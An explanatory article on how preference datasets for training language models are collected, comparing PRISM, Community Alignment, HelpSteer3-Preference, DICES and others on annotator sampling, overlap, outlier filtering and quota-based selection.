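# Preference datasets that reflect a population's values: sampling, annotator overlap and written explanations

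## What is a preference dataset, and what would it mean for one to reflect a population?

A preference dataset is a collection of choices that people have made between answers from a language model. Developers use it after a model's initial training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. At that stage, the model imitates the text, including its abuse and errors, so developers have to push it toward answers that people want. Writing rules for those answers is hard. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it, so developers show them some answers and ask which is best.

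The people who make these choices are called annotators. Many are paid workers whom a company recruits through an online platform, but the model they help train answers questions from a much larger public. How it answers questions about religion, family or politics depends partly on who the annotators were and what they were shown.

### From one choice to a trained model

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the message "I'm struggling with a loss" to show how values enter everyday requests. One reply comforts the user by appealing to their faith, while another leaves religion out and reminds them that healing takes time. An annotator reads the message (the prompt) and the replies (the candidate answers) and picks the better one, and this choice is called a preference comparison. Some interfaces show four candidate answers instead of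 two, and developers then usually split the choice into pairs that each set the chosen answer against one of the others.

The best-known way to train on such choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It needs a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers commonly fit the scores to the annotators' choices with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

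P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

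Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the reward model scores the chosen answer two points higher than the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13, and if it scores it two points lower, the penalty is about 2.13. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A further penalty, weighted by β, grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that this penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it has seen, and because the language model can otherwise end up producing only a single high-scoring reply.

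Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any set of scores, one can write down exactly which language model would do best under the drift penalty. Turned around, the result expresses an answer's score through the language model itself:

rA = β × log(p(A) / q(A)) + c

In this equation, p(A) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer A, q(A) is the probability under the starting model, and c depends only on the prompt. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, c cancels. Developers can therefore put the probabilities directly into the formula and train the language model on the comparisons. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the step is larger when the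 model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

Both routes assume that each answer has one score, the same for everybody. That is reasonable for some prompts. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a 2024 dataset of conversations between people and 21 language models, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model named Jacob Zuma, the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the user preferred the second reply. Anyone who disagreed would have been mistaken. The assumption fits the grieving user's case less well. If 60 of 100 annotators choose the religious reply, the best-fitting gap in scores is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The gap would be the same if 60 devout people and 40 non-religious people had each been certain of their choice, or if all 100 had been nearly indifferent with a slight lean toward the religious reply. Halpern and colleagues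 describe the underlying premise as that annotators are interchangeable and their conflicting choices are noisy readings of a common truth. DPO keeps this premise. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it changes where the scores are represented but provides no theory of whose preferences count.

### An early dataset and its annotators

In April 2022, Anthropic described one of the first large preference datasets, known as HH for "helpful and harmless". It contains about 160,000 comparisons (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Workers chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

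One example in the written instructions was a household that had a cat and had just got a dog. A reply counted as bad if the AI invented a statistic about multi-pet homes or claimed to have a son who was good with animals. Advice to introduce the pets slowly and to see a professional if serious problems arose counted as good. Otherwise, Anthropic largely let workers apply their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful.

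At one stage, roughly 20 US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic kept on the workers whose conversations were the most varied and sophisticated, which was a sensible way to find good writers but not typical Americans. In an anonymous survey of its workers, 82% of the 115 general workers who replied were white. Of the 28 "select" workers, who received the high-priority tasks, 68% were white and none was older than 54.

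Zhang and colleagues give 115 as the total number of HH annotators and describe the 28 as a subset who made most of the comparisons. Anthropic's table contradicts this, since two of the 28 were aged 18 to 24 and none of the 115 was. The 28 and the 115 were separate groups of survey respondents, and there may have been more than 143 annotators in total.

HH also had only one annotator per prompt, and the data do not show which choices came from the same person. Judgments did differ, with Anthropic's researchers agreeing with the workers only about 63% of the time.

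The project could still serve its purpose, which was to test a training technique. Bai and colleagues said they did not intend to define "helpful" and "harmless" for others. But they found that their reward model's scores predicted the workers' choices well, and concluded that future users would prefer the trained model at a predictable rate "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". Researchers designed later datasets to meet that condition.

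Whether a developer needs a dataset that reflects a population depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, so the designers may overrule them freely and should recruit whoever imitates that judgment best. In the second, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact, for which expertise matters, or about what a community thinks, for which a cross-section of the community is enough. In the third, annotators hold a kind of authority, like a small legislature. Coyne argues that they can claim this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

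The right way to check annotators' work also depends on their role. High agreement is a good sign when they apply a company's policy or report a fact, but it is the wrong test when they are there to represent a divided public.

### Four meanings of "reflecting a population"

A claim that a preference dataset reflects a population may be about the annotators, their recorded choices, the material they chose from, or the model trained on the data. The claim can be true of one of these without being true of the others.

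In the most familiar sense, which comes from opinion polling, a preference dataset reflects a population if its annotators resemble that population, with young and old, religious and secular, and urban and rural people included in roughly their true proportions. This depends on who is recruited, and it does not guarantee anything about what happens to the annotators' choices afterwards.

A dataset can also reflect a population by preserving its annotators' disagreements. If developers store only the majority's choice, those disagreements are lost, however well the annotators were recruited. Disaggregated data keep each annotator's judgments separate and link them to an anonymous identifier. PRISM does this, but its annotators wrote their own prompts, so when two of them choose differently, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the people or the prompts. Community Alignment,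 the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, therefore includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged.

Not all recorded disagreement is about values, however. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer without holding any real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the question. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

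The prompts and candidate answers must also let annotators express their values. If both replies to the grieving user are secular, a devout annotator still has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular reply, however carefully the annotators were recruited. Zhang and colleagues relabelled the choices between PRISM's existing answers as if the annotator always favoured one set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on the result barely moved toward those values, because the candidate answers differed too little.

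Finally, the trained model may not serve the population. Halpern and colleagues list three ways that training has to generalise: from the answers people judged to new answers, from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts, and from the annotators to all users. They add that a reward model with all the right properties can still produce a language model that lacks them. There may also be no single model that most people would choose. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, looked for the most popular of their 21 models among American participants. When it appeared beside other models, participants rated it highest only 45% of the time. Even if a developer had measured these preferences without error and given everyone the most popular model, many people would have preferred a different one.

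### The target population and the sample

All of this assumes a target population, meaning the people whose values the dataset should reflect. It might be the adults of one country, the users of generative AI, or the users of a single product. A dataset that reflects one of these groups can misrepresent another.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, insist that developers declare the target, and they use an invented example to show what can go wrong when a claim covers only the population as a whole. Two groups of equal size choose between two options. Option A is preferred by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, so the overall split is 50–50. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall split exactly, even though it reverses the two groups' preferences. Checking smaller groups would expose the error,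 but each further division by age, gender or religion leaves fewer respondents to estimate from.

Once developers have named a target population, they can draw people from it with a probability sample, in which every member has a known, nonzero chance of selection. For example, a survey institute might draw addresses at random from a national register. Random selection guards against bias in all traits at once, including those nobody thought to measure, and it lets statisticians calculate how far the result is likely to be from the true value. Refusals weaken these advantages, and the method is slow and costly.

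To build a matched online panel, a company selects from a pool of volunteers who have signed up for paid surveys, so that certain traits occur in the same proportions as in the census. Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's British and American samples this way through the platform Prolific, which matched them on age, ethnicity and gender. They later found that the samples still differed somewhat from recent census figures.

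Matching a sample to a population on some traits also doesn't directly make it match on others. Only 10% of PRISM's 1,500 participants said in late 2023 that they were not familiar at all with language models. That may not be much of a problem if the target population is people who use such models, but it could be a serious one if the target is all adults, because people who avoid the technology may want different things from it.

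The word "representative" therefore means little unless one knows which traits were matched. Zhang and colleagues use "nationally representative" for a survey of 15,000 people in five countries that they commissioned from the polling company YouGov. Its samples were matched on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. Community Alignment has different participants, and parts of it are matched only on age, gender and ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues call those parts "balanced", a weaker word, although PRISM had called samples matched on the same three traits representative.

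### Three aims for the same data

Developers may want a preference dataset for different ends, and the ends make different demands on it.

One aim is to find a single compromise behaviour, so that everyone receives the same model. For the grieving user, this might be a warm reply that mentions faith as one of several possible sources of strength. To do this, developers need sound estimates of how many people hold each view and an aggregation method, which is any rule that turns many people's judgments into one score, ranking or behaviour.

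A different aim is for a model to reproduce the distribution of views in a population. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a city where half the residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change. If asked repeatedly, the model should give those answers in about those proportions. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish this from covering the range of views that people actually hold, since a model can present every view and still be badly wrong about how common each one is. They also distinguish it from following a perspective that the user specifies. Matching frequencies makes sense for a tool that estimates public opinion, but less sense for someone in mourning, who reads one reply and doesn't benefit from other users receiving a different one.

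Personalization, the remaining aim, fits the model to the individual, so that a devout user and a secular one receive different replies. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a related but separate problem, since predicting one person's taste accurately does not show that a system represents a population, and matching a population does not show that it suits any particular person. The two problems also need different data. If a thousand people each judged the same single prompt, their answers would show in detail how opinion divides on that prompt, but would be almost useless for learning what any one of them wants elsewhere. Five hundred judgments from each of twenty people would reveal much more about each person's preferences, but little about how opinion divides across a population.

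## How were the main datasets collected?

PRISM and Community Alignment both collect people's own opinions. PRISM's annotators filled in a long survey about themselves and then had a few conversations on subjects of their choosing. Community Alignment's annotators had several times as many conversations per person, some of which opened with a prompt that other people also judged. HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators judge the quality of answers, and DICES, an earlier collection of safety judgments, are useful comparisons.

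### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Annotators recruited through Prolific read a short introduction to language models before starting the survey. They wrote instructions for an AI model to follow in every task, including any behaviour they didn't want to see. They also described their own values, such as those they would want to teach their children, and often mentioned honesty, hard work and empathy. They described their religion and ethnicity in their own words, because no fixed list fits every country.

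Annotators also used sliders in the survey to rate how much various traits of a language model mattered. Most agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average scores between 86 and 89 out of 100. Annotators were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and many scores far above and below it.

Each annotator then had six conversations. Two could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the annotator, and two had to be about something controversial in their community or country. The annotator typed an opening message, and up to four of the 21 models replied. Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings and annotators would not tire of reading.

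The annotator rated each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number, because people tend to anchor later scores to earlier ones they have seen. A slider captures more information than a simple choice. Scores of 90, 85, 40 and 10 produce the same ranking as 52, 51, 50 and 49, but only the first set shows two good replies and two poor ones. Researchers can also turn ratings into preference comparisons, but they cannot recover ratings from comparisons. However, one person's 70 may be another's 50, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the scale takes more thought and adds some noise.

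The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. At each later turn, the annotator rated two replies from that model, and these replies tended to be similar and get similar scores. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns. At the end, the annotator rated the chosen model on qualities such as how well it wrote, indicated how much each quality had influenced their choice, and wrote a comment on the whole conversation, averaging 29 words. Because each comment covers several turns, it can be hard to connect to a particular choice.

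The whole task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. All 1,500 annotators completed the survey, and 1,396 of them went on to produce 8,011 conversations, with 27,172 turns and 68,371 rated replies. The annotators lived in 38 countries. The often-quoted figure of 75 is the number of countries they were born in.

PRISM's anonymous identifiers let researchers go back to the same people. Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 of them chat with four models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a model fine-tuned on everyone's PRISM ratings to the same model without that training. Adapting the model to each person's own past ratings brought only a marginal further gain, possibly because six short conversations are too few to learn an individual's taste.

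### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues collected Community Alignment in two waves, from 10 April to 5 May and from 19 September to 7 October 2025. The second wave targeted groups that the first had under-recruited. A data-labelling company hired the annotators and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education.

Annotators started with ten training tasks, each a conversation of several turns in the same format as the later tasks. Some tasks were attention tests, in which only one of the four answers was relevant to the prompt. In one example, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, and the answers were an essay, a joke, a recipe and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The essay is the only sensible choice whatever someone believes about religion or family, so the test can catch inattention without penalising an unusual opinion.

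Zhang and colleagues removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests. They also organised annotators into groups of 500 from the same country and language, and let a group move on only when it had passed at least 85% of its tests. This threshold was fairly lenient. Someone clicking at random passes a quarter of the time, so a group could reach 85% even if a fifth of its members clicked at random, as long as everyone else passed every test (0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 25% = 85%). Tests also made up only 9.4% of the training tasks, so a careless annotator may not have seen two of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had auditors read samples of the annotators' written explanations. In total, they removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks.

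After training, annotators began with conversations that opened with fixed prompts. The 1,146 English prompts covered everyday uses such as travel plans, product recommendations, career advice and help with writing, and professional translators produced the versions in other languages. For each prompt, the annotator picked one of four candidate answers. A model had written most of these answers together so that they would express different values. The annotator then wrote the next message, chose among four new answers, and continued for two to four turns in total. In later conversations, annotators also wrote the opening message. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's wording to ask for a subject that was important to the annotator or represented their values.

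Annotators were told to go by "your own opinion and personal preferences" and to ignore what the company or other people might value, as well as news articles and social media trends. Nobody's opinions are free of such influences, so the rule makes most sense as a warning against looking for an approved answer.

Different annotators' choices are directly comparable only at the first turn of conversations that start with a fixed prompt, because each person writes their own messages from the second turn on and the conversations diverge. Some of the 2,582 shared prompts with at least ten annotators must be repeats, since Zhang and colleagues wrote only 1,146 in English. The larger number presumably includes translations as separate prompts.

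The completed dataset, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% come with a written explanation. In each comparison, an annotator chose one of four answers at one turn of a conversation. This doesn't rank the other three answers or measure how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen one. In PRISM, by contrast, the ratings of four answers rank all of them if no two ratings are the same.

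Community Alignment partly makes up for this by collecting more data from each person. The median annotator completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM, and the most active annotator completed 249 conversations. This makes the data more useful for personalization.

### Judging quality instead of expressing values

HelpSteer3-Preference also consists of people's choices between model answers, but Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected them to help developers train more capable models for general questions, science, programming and languages other than English. The team worked at the chipmaker Nvidia and released the data in March 2025. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, those who judged code needed software engineering experience, and those who worked in other languages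 had to be fluent in them.

An annotator saw a prompt from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with two answers from different models. They rated each answer for correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts.

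The guidelines ranked helpfulness first, correctness second and clarity third, and let annotators favour an answer for its length or complexity only if the two were otherwise tied. One example asked who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first answer correctly named Spain but gave the wrong date and city. The second named England, with the right date and city. Annotators were supposed to prefer the first because it got the main point right, and choosing the second would have been a mistake whatever the annotator's values.

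Three to five people judged each pair of answers. Wang and colleagues discarded a pair if anyone had marked both answers as invalid. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgments that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those differed by more than two points. They took such a gap as a sign that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something. This filtering left 40,476 pairs, each scored by averaging its three judgments and rounding the result.

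Suppose five people use the same scale to compare the two replies to the grieving user and give scores of 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3, where positive numbers favour the secular reply. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.67 and round to 2. The dataset then shows a clear preference for the secular reply and close agreement among the annotators. It has no record of the two people who preferred the religious reply, one of them as strongly as the scale allowed.

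Removing scores that are far from the rest is reasonable if the scores are estimates of an answer's quality, because those scores probably contain large errors and removing them brings the average closer to the true quality. But a dataset about values is meant to show how opinions are distributed. People with unusual opinions are part of that distribution, so leaving them out makes the estimate worse.

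The loss grows over a whole dataset. Suppose that on many prompts, 80% of a population prefer one kind of answer and 20% prefer another, all equally strongly. Five randomly chosen people judge each prompt, and the filter keeps three who agree. The minority will make up at least three of the five on only about 6% of prompts, so a view held by 20% of the population will appear in about 6% of the labels, and every label will look unanimous.

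Some unusual judgments are mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish annotation errors from differences that reflect genuine ambiguity or people's different perspectives. Errors come from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface, and better training and clearer instructions can reduce them. Xu and colleagues argue that dataset builders should preserve the other differences as ends in themselves (*Selbstzweck* is German for "an end in itself").

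In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged the same answers, HelpSteer2 (a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference) and MultiPref. Annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's. The researchers read a sample of these cases and noted one or more likely causes for each. Errors in the answers played a part in 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases and 14% of the MultiPref cases. Disagreement about length was more common, at 44% and 38%. For example, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one model replied with 356 words and the other with 53.

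Even in a dataset about quality, filtering out outliers removes many differences in taste along with the mistakes. It also affects the usual measure of reliability, weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues calculated 0.39 for HelpSteer2 with all its judgments included. Wang and colleagues report 0.88 for HelpSteer2-Preference, a related dataset with outliers removed, and 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference. The rating tasks were not identical, so filtering may not explain the entire gap. But it produced part of the agreement, and Wang and colleagues themselves list it among the reasons for their high figure.

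The annotators' training may also have affected their scores. The company Scale AI managed the general, science and programming annotators, whose scores cluster around "better" in either direction. The company Translated managed the multilingual annotators, whose scores cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firmer judgments, but they also consider it possible that the multilingual prompts were easier and the models' answers closer in quality.

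### DICES

Most annotation projects ask three to five people about each item. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google (2023) collected 60 to 70 judgments on each of 990 chatbot conversations, from 173 people in the United States and India. They also had each of 123 Americans judge all 350 conversations in a second set.

In the DICES conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Each annotator read up to five turns and answered questions about the chatbot's last message, such as whether it could cause harm, showed unfair bias or contained misinformation. If an annotator answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe in that person's view. Annotators had no alternative reply to compare with the last message, so DICES contains safety judgments but no preference comparisons.

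For the 350 conversations, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of annotators in twelve groups, combining three age bands with four ethnic categories. Equal groups make it easier to compare, say, young Black and older Asian annotators. They don't match the make-up of the American population, so anyone who wanted a national estimate would have to reweight them.

Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 of the 123 people, and 13 of the 173 in the larger set, for poor work. To find people who rushed, they checked how often each person took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time per conversation, which was 120 seconds. Like an attention test, this check doesn't depend on the person's opinions. They also removed people who had given every conversation the same label, but someone who honestly considered all 350 conversations acceptable would give the same labels as someone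 clicking through them. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from noise needs more work.

Agreement with experts would have been a worse test for deciding which annotators to exclude. Google's safety specialists and the majority of annotators disagreed on 34% of the 350 conversations, and usually it was the specialists who considered the conversation unsafe. Excluding annotators who disagreed with the specialists would have removed much of the disagreement that Aroyo and colleagues had set out to study.

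### The datasets side by side

The table also includes *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI released in January 2026. People ranked four answers to each prompt, then rated or wrote criteria for what a good answer should do.

| Dataset | People | Countries | Languages | People judging each prompt | Explanations | Traits matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | Almost all English | 1 | One comment per conversation | Age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US samples; gender elsewhere where possible |
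| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts; 1 for annotators' own prompts | 44% of comparisons | Age, gender and ethnicity, in balanced subsets totalling 2,215 people |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Over 6,400 | 77, including regions | English and 13 others | 3–5, cut to 3 | One or two sentences per judgment | Recruited by skill for science, code and languages |
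| DICES, 990 conversations | 173, of whom 13 removed | 2 | English | 60–70 | Reasons picked from a list | Spread across gender in each country |
| DICES, 350 conversations | 123, of whom 19 removed | 1 | English | 123 before removals | Reasons picked from a list | Roughly equal groups by age, gender and ethnicity |
| CoVal | About 1,000 | 19 | English in the published examples | About 17 on average | Rated criteria, with the option to add one's own | Described separately by OpenAI |

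A dataset can cover many countries without being representative. HelpSteer3-Preference covers the most countries of these datasets, but 57% of the annotators for its general questions were in the United States and another 17% were in Britain. Community Alignment covers only five countries but has at least 500 people in each.

### Was Community Alignment the first with overlap?

Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with prompt-level overlap, which means that several annotators judge the same candidate answers to the same prompt. They mention in a footnote that DICES also had several annotators per conversation but dealt only with safety. It is fair to exclude DICES, since it contains no choices between answers.

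HelpSteer2 and MultiPref are a bigger problem for the claim, which is wrong if taken literally. Three to five people judged each of HelpSteer2's roughly 12,000 pairs of answers, and four people judged each of MultiPref's 10,000. Both datasets cover general requests, mostly from real users. The overlap was easy to miss at first because HelpSteer2 originally came with only the average scores, as Xu and colleagues point out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual judgments from both datasets in October 2024, several months before the first wave of Community Alignment. They also mention a 2023 dataset that had multiple preference judgments on prompts written by a model.

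In their conclusion, Zhang and colleagues make the narrower claim that Community Alignment is the first dataset to combine annotator overlap with written explanations. HelpSteer3-Preference had already done this in March 2025, when three to five people judged each pair and gave a short reason for each judgment.

Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for many of its prompts, while earlier preference datasets had three to five. It also differed from them in asking people for their own opinions, without a guideline on what makes an answer good, and it kept the choices of those who disagreed with the majority. CoVal has more annotators per prompt on average, but it came out in January 2026, six months after the first version of Community Alignment.

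## How is a pool of annotators matched to a population?

Paid annotators are rarely a cross-section of the public. Online workers tend to be younger and better educated than average, and some of those who accept a task never finish it. Developers can respond in three ways. They can set quotas while recruiting, so that each group fills only its share of the places. They can recruit more freely and then select a balanced subset. Or they can keep everyone and give more weight to responses from under-represented groups.

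Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), who describe Meta's survey-weighting software *balance*, trace the mismatch between a sample and its population to three kinds of error. Coverage error arises when some people have no chance of being asked, such as adults without internet access in an online survey. Non-response error arises when the people who take part differ from those who decline. Sampling error arises from chance in who is selected from those who can be reached, and it is the only one of the three that shrinks as the sample grows.

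A huge sample can still be misleading, as it was in the poll that the magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 US presidential election. The magazine wrote to 10 million people on lists of its readers, telephone owners and club members, and about 2.4 million replied. It predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. The lists had left out many poorer voters, and people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply.

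When Kirk and colleagues recruited for PRISM, they looked for fluent English speakers living in their country of birth. All 6,584 such workers that Prolific had in Africa were in South Africa, so no quota or weight could have added the views of Nigerians living in Nigeria.

### Quotas during recruitment

To set quotas, a developer looks up each group's share of the population, multiplies it by the planned sample size, and reserves that many places for the group. If women make up 51% of a country's adults and the planned sample is 300 people, 153 places go to women. Once those are full, the recruiting platform accepts no more women.

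Prolific could supply census-matched samples only in Britain and the United States. Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places in each country, which they describe, generously, as the minimum for a statistical guarantee of representativeness. A truly random sample of 300 would usually give a result within about 6 percentage points of the true value on an evenly split question, but recruiting 300 people does not ensure that those who volunteer are representative.

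The samples missed their targets for several reasons. Prolific matched the share of people with each trait, but not with each combination of traits. If places for a group filled too slowly, as can happen with people over 65, Prolific gave those places to other groups. Cyberattacks also interrupted some participants, who came back to finish after someone similar had taken their place. Kirk and colleagues paid and kept both the returning participants and their replacements. The final American sample had 386 people and the British one had 341.

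They then compared both samples with recent census figures. They left out anyone who had withheld the relevant details, had given a non-binary gender (which the census tables did not include) or had not completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. The British sample matched the census fairly closely. The American sample had too many white and middle-aged people and too few in the "Other" category, which included Hispanic participants.

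To improve the match, Kirk and colleagues calculated how many people each combination of age, gender and ethnicity should contribute to a sample of 300. They drew that number at random, or took everyone available if there were too few. This left 243 people in Britain and 230 in the United States, with group shares still off by up to about 7 percentage points, or 10 to 15 people. The British sample still had too few people over 65, and the American one too many white people. Kirk and colleagues note a trade-off, since a smaller sample is likely to be less representative on traits nobody measured.

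### Why matching each trait does not match their combinations

Suppose a population is half women and half over 45, and each of the four combinations of gender and age makes up a quarter of it. A sample of 50 younger women and 50 older men matches the population's shares of women and of people over 45, but it contains no older women or younger men.

The sample still gives the right average if women differ from men by the same amount at every age, because the average then depends only on the total shares of women and older people. But suppose 80% of older women prefer the religious reply to the grieving user, compared with 40% of everyone else. The true figure for the population is 50%, but the sample gives 40%.

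Developers usually match traits one at a time and accept that some combinations of traits will be over- or underrepresented, because the number of combinations grows quickly with each added trait. Kirk and colleagues set quotas for every combination of six age bands, two genders and five ethnic categories, which makes 60 combinations for 300 people. Their target for Black women aged 18 to 24 was 0.83 of a person, and they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to choose from. Adding four levels of education would have produced 240 combinations.

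### Selecting a balanced subset

Zhang and colleagues gave their data-labelling company target shares for Community Alignment's annotators, but the people who completed the work didn't match those targets. After the second wave of recruitment, the researchers selected a balanced subset of annotators in each country. They used an algorithm made for choosing the members of citizens' assemblies, which are panels of ordinary people who meet to discuss a policy question.

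Organisers of a citizens’ assembly invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2–5% agree to take part. Some groups, such as university graduates, are usually overrepresented among these volunteers. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) set out to choose a panel that meets quotas while keeping the volunteers’ chances of selection as equal as possible. Each quota is a range, so a panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with similar ranges for age groups and levels of education.

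Filling quotas conflicts with giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection. If a pool has 70 men and 30 women, and a panel of 20 must be half women, each woman has a one-in-three chance of selection and each man a one-in-seven chance. When quotas cover several traits, the chances can become far more unequal than the quotas require. An older algorithm, used by the Sortition Foundation in Britain, picked people one at a time and tried to avoid choices that would break a quota later. It found valid panels, but it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection, typically those with several traits that were too common in the pool.

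Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm designs a lottery over whole panels. It starts with some panels that meet every quota and sets each panel's chance of being drawn so that the volunteer least likely to be selected has the highest possible chance. It breaks ties by raising the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on. It then adds another valid panel that would make the lottery fairer and recalculates the chances, repeating this until no further panel would help. The resulting lottery is provably as fair as the quotas allow, and the final panel is drawn from it at random. The algorithm needs only a small fraction of the possible panels, which are usually too numerous to list.

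Flanigan and colleagues tested the new algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 places, so an equal chance would have been 6.4% each. The older algorithm gave the volunteer least likely to be chosen a chance of at most 0.03%, and the new one raised this to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance under the new algorithm was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. In the one assembly where they examined groups defined by several traits, the new algorithm represented those groups about as well as the older one.

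Equal chances of selection matter in an assembly because its members gain political influence. Fairness to volunteers was less pressing for Community Alignment, whose annotators had already done the work and been paid. The lottery is still useful for a dataset because it avoids systematically dropping people with particular combinations of traits. However, it cannot correct for how people entered the pool. Community Alignment's pool came from a company's paid workforce, whereas an assembly's comes from random invitations.

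The table gives each group's share of the full pool, followed by its share of the balanced subset.

| Country | People in pool | People in subset | Women | Aged 55 and over | Some or completed graduate study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 42.5%, 45.0% | 7.8%, 8.0% | 21.9%, 21.2% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 40.4%, 45.3% | 7.7%, 17.3% | 50.1%, 48.0% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 30.1%, 45.0% | 4.2%, 5.9% | 29.3%, 29.0% |
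| Italy | 531 | 290 | 42.9%, 45.2% | 8.9%, 16.2% | 44.6%, 39.7% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 44.0%, 45.1% | 12.2%, 18.0% | 41.7%, 41.4% |

The scarcest group limits the size of a subset. If the pool has 39 people from a group that must make up at least 17.3% of the subset, the subset cannot have more than 39/0.173, or about 225 people. This seems to have happened in France, where the percentages imply that the subset of 225 includes all 39 annotators aged 55 and over. They also imply that Italy's subset includes all 47 of its annotators in that age group. In India, women were the scarce group, and the subset includes about 349 of the 359 women in the pool but only about half of the men. Another 39 older annotators in France might have let Zhang and colleagues keep nearly twice as many people there.

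"Balanced" also allows for some error. Zhang and colleagues accepted a group if its share was within 5 percentage points of the target, or within 10 for people aged 55 and over in France and Italy. They aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but women make up about 45% of the subset in all five countries, which is at the limit of the tolerance. Because women are underrepresented in every country, combining the countries doesn't cancel out the error.

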